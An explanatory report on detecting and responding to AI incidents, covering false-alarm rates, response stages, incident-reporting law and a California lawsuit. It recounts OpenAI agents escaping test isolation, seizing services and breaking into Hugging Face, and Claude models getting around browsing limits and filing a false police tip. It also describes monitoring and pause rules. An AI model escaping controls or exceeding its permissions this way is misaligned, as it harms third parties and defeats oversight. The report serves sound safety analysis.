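Alarms for errors and delays don't go off when an assistant misreads an invoice. A harmful action can even look like a success on the operator's screen, because the tool call worked.

To catch wrong answers, a deployer has to check their content. Ordinary software can compare the amount in a reply with the amount in the accounts database, but people have to review a random sample of answers that have no single correct value, such as summaries of a dispute. If 1% of answers are wrong and reviewers check 50 a day, they have a 39% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. But an assistant whose behaviour hasn't changed also makes occasional mistakes, so one wrong answer isn't enough to show a change. Reviewers have to compare the error rate with its usual level, which can take a thousand answers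 or more, as in a drift test.

Users' behaviour is a signal that is easier to collect. If workers suddenly start rewriting far more of the assistant's drafts, something has probably changed. This works only for mistakes that users can see, and it would have done little to expose GPT-4o's flattery, which many users liked.

### The false-alarm problem

When attacks are rare, most alarms from detectors of malicious sessions are false, as they are for backdoor and malware scanners. Suppose a company handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 99 correct ones.

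| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged session is really malicious is

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the staff need about 840 hours to find the 99 real attacks. They may well start dismissing alarms without reading them long before they finish.

Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than raising the catch rate, because even a perfect catch rate would detect only one more attack. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would still leave about 1,000 false alarms. For half of all alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless sessions.

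Few detectors are that precise, so companies combine several checks. Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the real attacks and only 1% of the false alarms. Staff then receive 94 real attacks and 100 false alarms, which they can review in about 16 hours, but the second check misses five more attacks. This calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If harmless text that triggers one tends to trigger the other, for instance because both are language models, many more false alarms will get through.

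Another approach is to watch for events that have almost no innocent explanation, such as someone using a canary token.

### From alarm to repair

Security teams handle incidents in stages. Standards such as NIST's SP 800-61 and the international ISO/IEC 27035 set out this process, according to Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, a study of incident response for AI agents. Suppose the email assistant has just sent a supplier the company's full payment list:

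1. Triage: staff decide whether the alarm is real, how serious it is and who is in charge. They also check whether the assistant is still sending files.
2. Containment: they stop further harm, for example by switching off the mail-sending tool. Workers can then still search their mail. If the cause is unclear, it is safer to switch off the whole assistant.
3. Evidence: they copy the logs, the assistant's memory, the system prompt and the supplier's original message before anyone alters them.
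4. Removal: they get rid of the cause, which may be a hidden instruction, a false memory, malware or an edited line in the system prompt.
5. Recovery: they restore the assistant from clean copies, rerun the regression tests and reconnect its tools one at a time.
6. Review: they work out why the defences failed and why the alarm came when it did, and change both.

Containing an incident can destroy evidence. Restarting an infected server may stop the malware but erase traces from its working memory. Clearing an AI assistant's long-term memory removes a planted instruction, along with the best evidence of where it came from. If data is still leaving the system, responders usually have to stop that first, and they can often do so without wiping anything by disconnecting the machine from the network.

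The right action depends on what went wrong.

| Problem | To stop it | To repair it | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | Disable the affected feature | Roll back the model, prompt or harness | Decisions people made on wrong answers |
| Infection by malware | Disconnect the machine | Rebuild it from a clean copy and replace its credentials | Theft and damage before the disconnection |
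| Malicious instructions in memory | Stop the agent from sending or acting | Clear the memory and delete the message that planted them | Messages the agent has already sent |
| Data theft | Revoke the stolen credentials and close the route | Replace every exposed secret | The thief's copies |

Rolling back to an earlier version works only if that version still exists and doesn't have the same fault. It can also be slow: OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. Disabling a feature is faster and needs no diagnosis, but users lose the feature. Unless staff know which memory entry is false, clearing memory also deletes harmless notes the user wanted to keep.

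Revoking credentials is often the most urgent step after a theft, since a stolen key works from anywhere until its issuer cancels it. If a machine is infected, staff should rebuild it before installing new keys, or the malware can steal those too.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability got past their isolation and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies have published accounts of their response. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, its summary in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), and *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026).

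| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | An alarm reports scanning inside the research network; staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test run | |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | |
| 7 July | The tests restart | |
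| 11–13 July | | The models break into production systems |
| 16 July | | The company announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | An alarm reports unusual use of internal accounts | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The company confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | The company announces that its models were responsible | |

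Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days with the help of a language model, which sorts its security records to separate real signals from daily noise. Several of these signals together pointed to a break-in. Combining checks eases the false-alarm problem because no single signal has to be conclusive.

OpenAI had three chances to act before the intrusion. On 27 June, staff correctly identified the source of the scanning, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. The alarm probably seemed less serious because people expect a test of hacking ability to produce activity that looks like hacking. On 5 July, staff took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw they had found. But they treated the incident mainly as a problem with that service. The leaders handling it did not understand the significance of the agents'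 messages to one another, although another team had seen some of this messaging in May. The tests restarted two days later, and by 8 July the agents were reaching the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Independent evidence on this point is limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore didn't cover how staff handled the alarms of 27 June and 5 July.

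#### Finding out who was responsible

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it knew that autonomous agents had carried it out but not which model they ran on or who controlled them. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July.)

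Even after the alarm on 19 July, OpenAI had no reason to connect its own models with the announcement. The connection emerged during routine clean-up, when staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. These three matches are strong evidence of a link, because an unrelated attacker would be unlikely to have left them all.

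Five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI said its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Without OpenAI's investigation, Hugging Face might have spent much longer searching for a criminal group.

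#### Forensic work that commercial models refused

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. The agents worked out the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack log to leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own servers, so the attack records and the credentials in them stayed within the company.

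Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before an incident, and it stresses that it isn't arguing against safety filters. Strict filters are understandable, since an attacker could also claim to be investigating an attack. Providers could approve security teams in advance, but those teams would still have to send stolen passwords and internal records to another company. A small company may struggle to copy Hugging Face's solution because a capable model needs expensive hardware.

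#### Containment and rebuilding

Hugging Face closed the flaws the intruders had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials they had reached. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. The intruders had read a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and its check of the software it publishes found no compromise.

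OpenAI had more to contain because its own model was the source of the attack. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and shut down 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They blocked the hacking test from running and initially cut off all outgoing connections from the research environment. They also started rebuilding the affected server cluster, including its database and storage.

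Stopping the model itself took longer. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and others derived from it. Staff then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alarm. To stop every copy of a model quickly, a company needs an accurate list of where the copies are.

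### New rules for alarms and pauses

Both companies have since tried to shorten the time between an alarm and a decision. At Hugging Face, where the intruders had moved through the company's systems over a weekend, a serious signal now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The monitors look for concerning signs such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of such a sign. The most severe alarms page staff day or night, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

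This rule reverses the approach of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If 99% of severe alarms were false, as in the earlier example, staff would have to clear each one in half an hour or keep halting legitimate research. The rule is therefore practical only for a small class of alarms that are usually right.

In August, OpenAI was also building tools to halt tests across the whole company, selected by type of work, agent or test, and a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page. A revised response plan will define which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. That should help with the problem of 5 July, when one team lacked information that another had.

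OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for. Earlier alarms had reached its staff without preventing the intrusion, so the new rules about who must act may matter more than the additional monitoring.

### A false tip to the police

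On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious incidents, which nobody had noticed when they happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
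- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a browsing tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects in the real world.

In the best-documented case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form for sending the Philadelphia police tips about an unsolved murder. It had reached the page about the murder while working on an automated assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

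Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms in general. Lists of forbidden actions tend to have gaps like this, so a list of permitted actions would have been safer for a model sent to random pages, though it would have made the tasks less varied.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it among the spam in the website's records. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports that they criticised the process for taking two months. The notification came 81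 days after the tip.

The delay is hard to excuse, but it happened partly because the form accepted the submission, so no error triggered an alarm. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that most of the cases emerged from a review of old transcripts that began in July. The reviewers started with security tests, then widened the search to other work with possible internet access. They sensibly looked for severe incidents before milder ones, but this meant they didn't reach the police tip until late in the review.

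Rijo also points out that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether such actions are common. The review was still under way when Anthropic published, so the total may rise.

Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. This is strong containment, but it also prevents tests of how models behave on real websites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time detector that the company had already built. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the detector blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

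That order of events matters for an action like the police tip, because nobody can recall a form after the model has sent it. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the October report. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools would handle a new kind of mistake.

### How organisations respond in public

These detailed accounts come from a few large companies. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader set of 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the actions that people or organisations reportedly took after each incident. The model found none in 2,803 articles, some of which may not have described an AI incident. The researchers classified 6,893 of the rest.

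The researchers began with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) list of 23 types of safety measure, compiled from published frameworks. The list did not cover some common events, such as lawsuits, so they added nine types for a total of 32. The table shows how often some responses appeared. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest figure across the three collections, and one incident can have several responses.

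| Reported response | Share of classified incidents |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the causes | 30–43% |
| Reporting of the incident | 29–42% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

The one-quarter figure may understate how often companies withdraw or restrict a faulty system, because news articles often cover lawsuits and fines but seldom mention a corrected line of code or a retrained model. Denial is probably also more common than the table suggests, because a company that stays silent rarely generates an article. The study records what organisations announced, without checking whether they did it or whether it worked.

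The classification is reasonably consistent. Two people independently labelled 300 incidents, and their labels overlapped by 66% (the labels they shared divided by all the labels either had used). The language model's labels overlapped more with each person's, at 76% and 81%. The two people's fairly low agreement suggests that the boundaries between categories are blurred. In a separate check, another AI model judged 87% of 375 extracted actions to be faithful to the article.

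### Can an agent handle its own incidents?

An agent can do a lot of damage in the minutes before a person responds to an alert. Xiao, Sun and Chen built AIR, a system that makes the agent respond to incidents itself. Developers write rules in plain language, and each rule specifies the tool that activates it, the condition that counts as an incident, and the repair. One rule applies whenever the agent runs code. If the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it must delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed.

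After each tool use, the agent checks the relevant rules against the current state of its environment. If it finds an incident, it carries out the repair and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running GPT-5. They gave the agents risky tasks from existing benchmarks and counted only those in which something went wrong.

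| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 96% | 122 of 122 repairable cases | 94% |
| Controls a simulated household robot | 143 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

The perfect repair rate for the coding agent is less impressive than it looks because it excludes 445 incidents. The researchers counted these as irreversible, for instance because the agent had already deleted a file or posted it online. AIR's checks run after each action, so for most of these incidents it could only prevent a repeat.

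Detection took about 7 to 12 seconds and repair another 11 to 26, much faster than a human team. The checks also made safe tasks take 44% longer for the robot and 40% longer for the browser agent. The researchers suggest running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent to reduce the delay.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, many of which closely resembled dangerous ones. With so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million sessions would produce about 350,000 false alarms, each ending a legitimate task. A company would need a far larger test before letting AIR interrupt its agents without human supervision.

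The test conditions also favoured AIR, because the researchers wrote its rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow to cover similar dangers, and others required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers recommend that people check such rules before use.

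AIR also relies on the agent that caused the incident to detect and repair it. That can work when the agent has made an ordinary mistake. But an agent following a hidden instruction may judge that nothing is wrong, or the instruction may tell it to skip the repair. Xiao and colleagues propose passing uncertain cases to a person, but a manipulated agent may not be uncertain. A separate monitor that the agent can't influence, and that can block actions before they happen, is a safer choice against attacks.

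## Who has to be told about an incident or a change?

As of December 2026, the law mostly requires companies to report serious harm and leaks of personal data. A company that leaks customers' chats usually has to tell a regulator within three days. If its assistant merely starts giving worse answers, the company often doesn't have to tell anyone.

### The main reporting duties

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
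|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (little effect before December 2027) | The provider, to a national market surveillance authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, the largest general-purpose models (since August 2025) | The model's provider, to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
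| GDPR | The organisation that decides how the data are used, to a data protection authority | A security breach affecting personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | A developer of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
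| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A large AI developer, to a new state office | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours |

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems has formally applied since August 2026 but has little effect yet. The duty, in Article 73, binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules and the rules on what providers of such systems must do, but it didn't list Article 73. The postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to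 apply Article 73. The final guidance had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, described the new timetable in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Once the duty takes effect, it will also restrict how a provider investigates. According to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. The provider may send an incomplete report and add the rest later, so informing them first need not delay the work for long.

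The duty for general-purpose models already applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These incidents must be reported "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which most of the large developers have signed, sets fixed deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

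OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the EU AI Act may not have required the report.

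The Act can be read to support either view. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it generally doesn't cover testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so some of a provider's duties can start before release. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

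California's law requires reports only from developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and only for four kinds of incident. They must report theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, they must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk is materially greater.

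### Three invented incidents

In the first case, a health company updates its assistant, which then tells some patients to wait when the earlier version would have told them to go to hospital. In the second, malware infects a server that runs a company's model and uses it to mine cryptocurrency for a week. In the third, an intruder copies 50,000 stored chats, many of them about users' health. All three companies operate in the EU, and the events happen in December 2026.

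| Duty | Changed advice | Malware on the server | Leaked chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Not in practice yet | Not in practice yet | Not in practice yet |
| AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Only if the model contributed to serious harm | Only if it led to a serious incident | Possibly, if the model was involved |
| GDPR | No | Only if it affected personal data | Yes |
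| SB 53 | No | Only if someone reached a frontier model's weights and a person died or was injured | No |

The patients' case depends heavily on whether the assistant is legally a medical device. If it is, the EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, and the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died or become seriously ill unexpectedly. The regulation also covers incidents that "might have led" to serious harm, so the company may have to report the bad advice even if every patient ignored it.

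The AI Act's definition covers only incidents that led to harm. If the assistant is a general chatbot that people happen to ask about their symptoms, and nobody is known to have been hurt, none of these laws requires a report. If a patient is seriously harmed, the provider of the underlying model may have to tell the AI Office, but only if it learns of the case. The hospital that treats the patient may never find out that a chatbot was involved.

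The company may also not have to report the malware, because stealing electricity is a crime against the company, not a breach of personal data. But if the same server held customers' prompts, the company has to work out whether the intruder could have read them. Missing logs don't excuse the company, because the GDPR requires it to report a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A large cloud host may separately have to give a first warning within 24 hours under NIS2, the EU's network security directive, if the attack seriously disrupts its service.

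The maker of the software through which the malware entered may also have a duty to report. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products since 11 September 2026. The company running the model wouldn't have to make that report unless it also made the vulnerable product.

The leak of chats is the clearest case. If a host stored the chats for the health company, the host must tell the company without undue delay. The company then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the leak to notify the authority. Because health data are sensitive, the company will probably have to tell the users as well.

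This duty doesn't cover every misuse of data. If the health company had instead trained a model on the chats after promising not to, it might have broken the rule on purpose limitation, but there would have been no security breach to report.

The 72 hours also start only when the company learns of the breach. Three of the AI hosts in Dragos's canary study had intruders in their systems and didn't know until Dragos told them, in one case after months. A short deadline does little for customers of a company that doesn't monitor its systems for breaches. It may also discourage monitoring, since a company that monitors poorly has fewer incidents to report.

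### Why most changes go unreported

The AI Act's main term for a regulated change, "substantial modification", excludes most changes that users notice. It applies to high-risk systems and means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the law before it goes on sale) and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change normally requires a new assessment. A new tone, a different refusal policy or a drop in accuracy may not qualify, and the provider is usually the first to decide whether it does.

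Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, and harmful answers in the training set made its behaviour much worse. If each question and answer had 500 tokens, one pass through them would total 3 million tokens. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion, so the fine-tuning would have used roughly 0.00002% as much computing.

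Editing a system prompt involves no training. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current duties apply mainly to the model, although many changes are made to the prompts, filters and routing around it. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it serves GPT-5 models, but OpenAI's own API does not apply the same filter. Customers can therefore get different behaviour from nominally the same model.

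SB 53 uses a similar term. It requires a public report before a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but doesn't define the phrase. The AI Act also has a second test, which the postponement law kept. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design undergoes "significant changes", although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to call their changes insignificant.

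### Should companies have to report more?

A wider duty would help because only the provider knows what it changed and when. Each deployer sees a small share of the errors and may blame its own software. If the health company in the example had bought its model from a provider, a dated notice would have prompted it to rerun its tests that day. Such notices are uncommon. In Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, only two of nine providers marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

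The main objections are cost and volume. If nine providers each made ten small changes a day, an authority would receive about 33,000 notices a year, most of them trivial. EU lawmakers cited a heavier than expected compliance burden as a reason for amending the AI Act, and more reports would increase that burden. Detailed notices could also reveal trade secrets.

Limiting the duty to important changes would reduce the number of notices, but providers often don't know in advance which changes are important. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have a subtle effect, but it made the model sycophantic. A rule that relied on OpenAI's prediction would not have covered that update. A rule triggered by any change would have, but it would also have required notices for thousands of others.

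Recording changes in a dated log that customers can search seems better than sending every change to a regulator. Deployers could check the log when their own results shift. Regulators could receive reports only of serious harm and of incidents that might easily have caused it, as medical device authorities do.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A company's public statements about safety can also get it into legal trouble, even where no reporting law applies. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office had opened an investigation in September and then demanded documents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

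The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about this. OpenAI had said it tested models in secure environments under constant monitoring, but the complaint alleges that it broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and kept testing. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges further attacks, including some on foreign government health databases. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

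The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These numbers alone don't show that OpenAI broke a reporting law. SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported as such only if it causes death or injury, so many of the incidents may have fallen outside that requirement.

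The complaint's title page lists a broader legal basis than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares. The state asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

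If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication separately, which could produce a far larger sum. Even so, an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

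No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI accepts that its models broke into Hugging Face and that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The parties still dispute whether it acted knowingly, deceived the public or created a public nuisance. Accounts of how OpenAI discovered the incident also differ. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report says its own staff first found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and then contacted Hugging Face.

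### What incident databases can show

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from voluntary disclosure and the press. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects and edits reports of harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) covers cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, and is not meant to count attacks on AI systems.

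By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023. It graded the evidence that AI was involved as confirmed for 146, strong for 110 and suspected for 33. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

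The list shows that such attacks happen and how attackers have carried them out. It doesn't show how fast they are increasing, because the count depends on three things:

reported attacks = actual attacks × share noticed × share of those published

The count could have risen from 80 to 177 without any increase in attacks. With 1,000 attacks in each year, for example, this would happen if the share that people noticed and published grew from 8% to 17.7%. Better reporting alone is a weaker explanation for the rise in the share of attacks that AI partly carried out, from 16% to 45% of the total. But security companies and journalists may prefer to publish those cases because they are more striking.

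Counts are even less useful for comparing companies, because a company that never searched for incidents would have nothing to publish and would look safer than one that searched and published its findings. Anthropic, for example, searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access and published what it found.

Companies can also share incident reports privately. In 2024 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, launched a scheme for members to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. Private reports can include technical details that would help attackers if published, and a warning can reach other companies before an investigation is complete. But outsiders can't check what members leave out, and anonymity makes it hard to tell whether two reports describe the same event.

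Companies also have reason to fear that disclosing incidents will count against them, since OpenAI's admission of 80 incidents is now part of the case against it. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. The state will instead publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. This may encourage fuller reports, but customers won't be able to tell from the summaries whether their own provider was involved.
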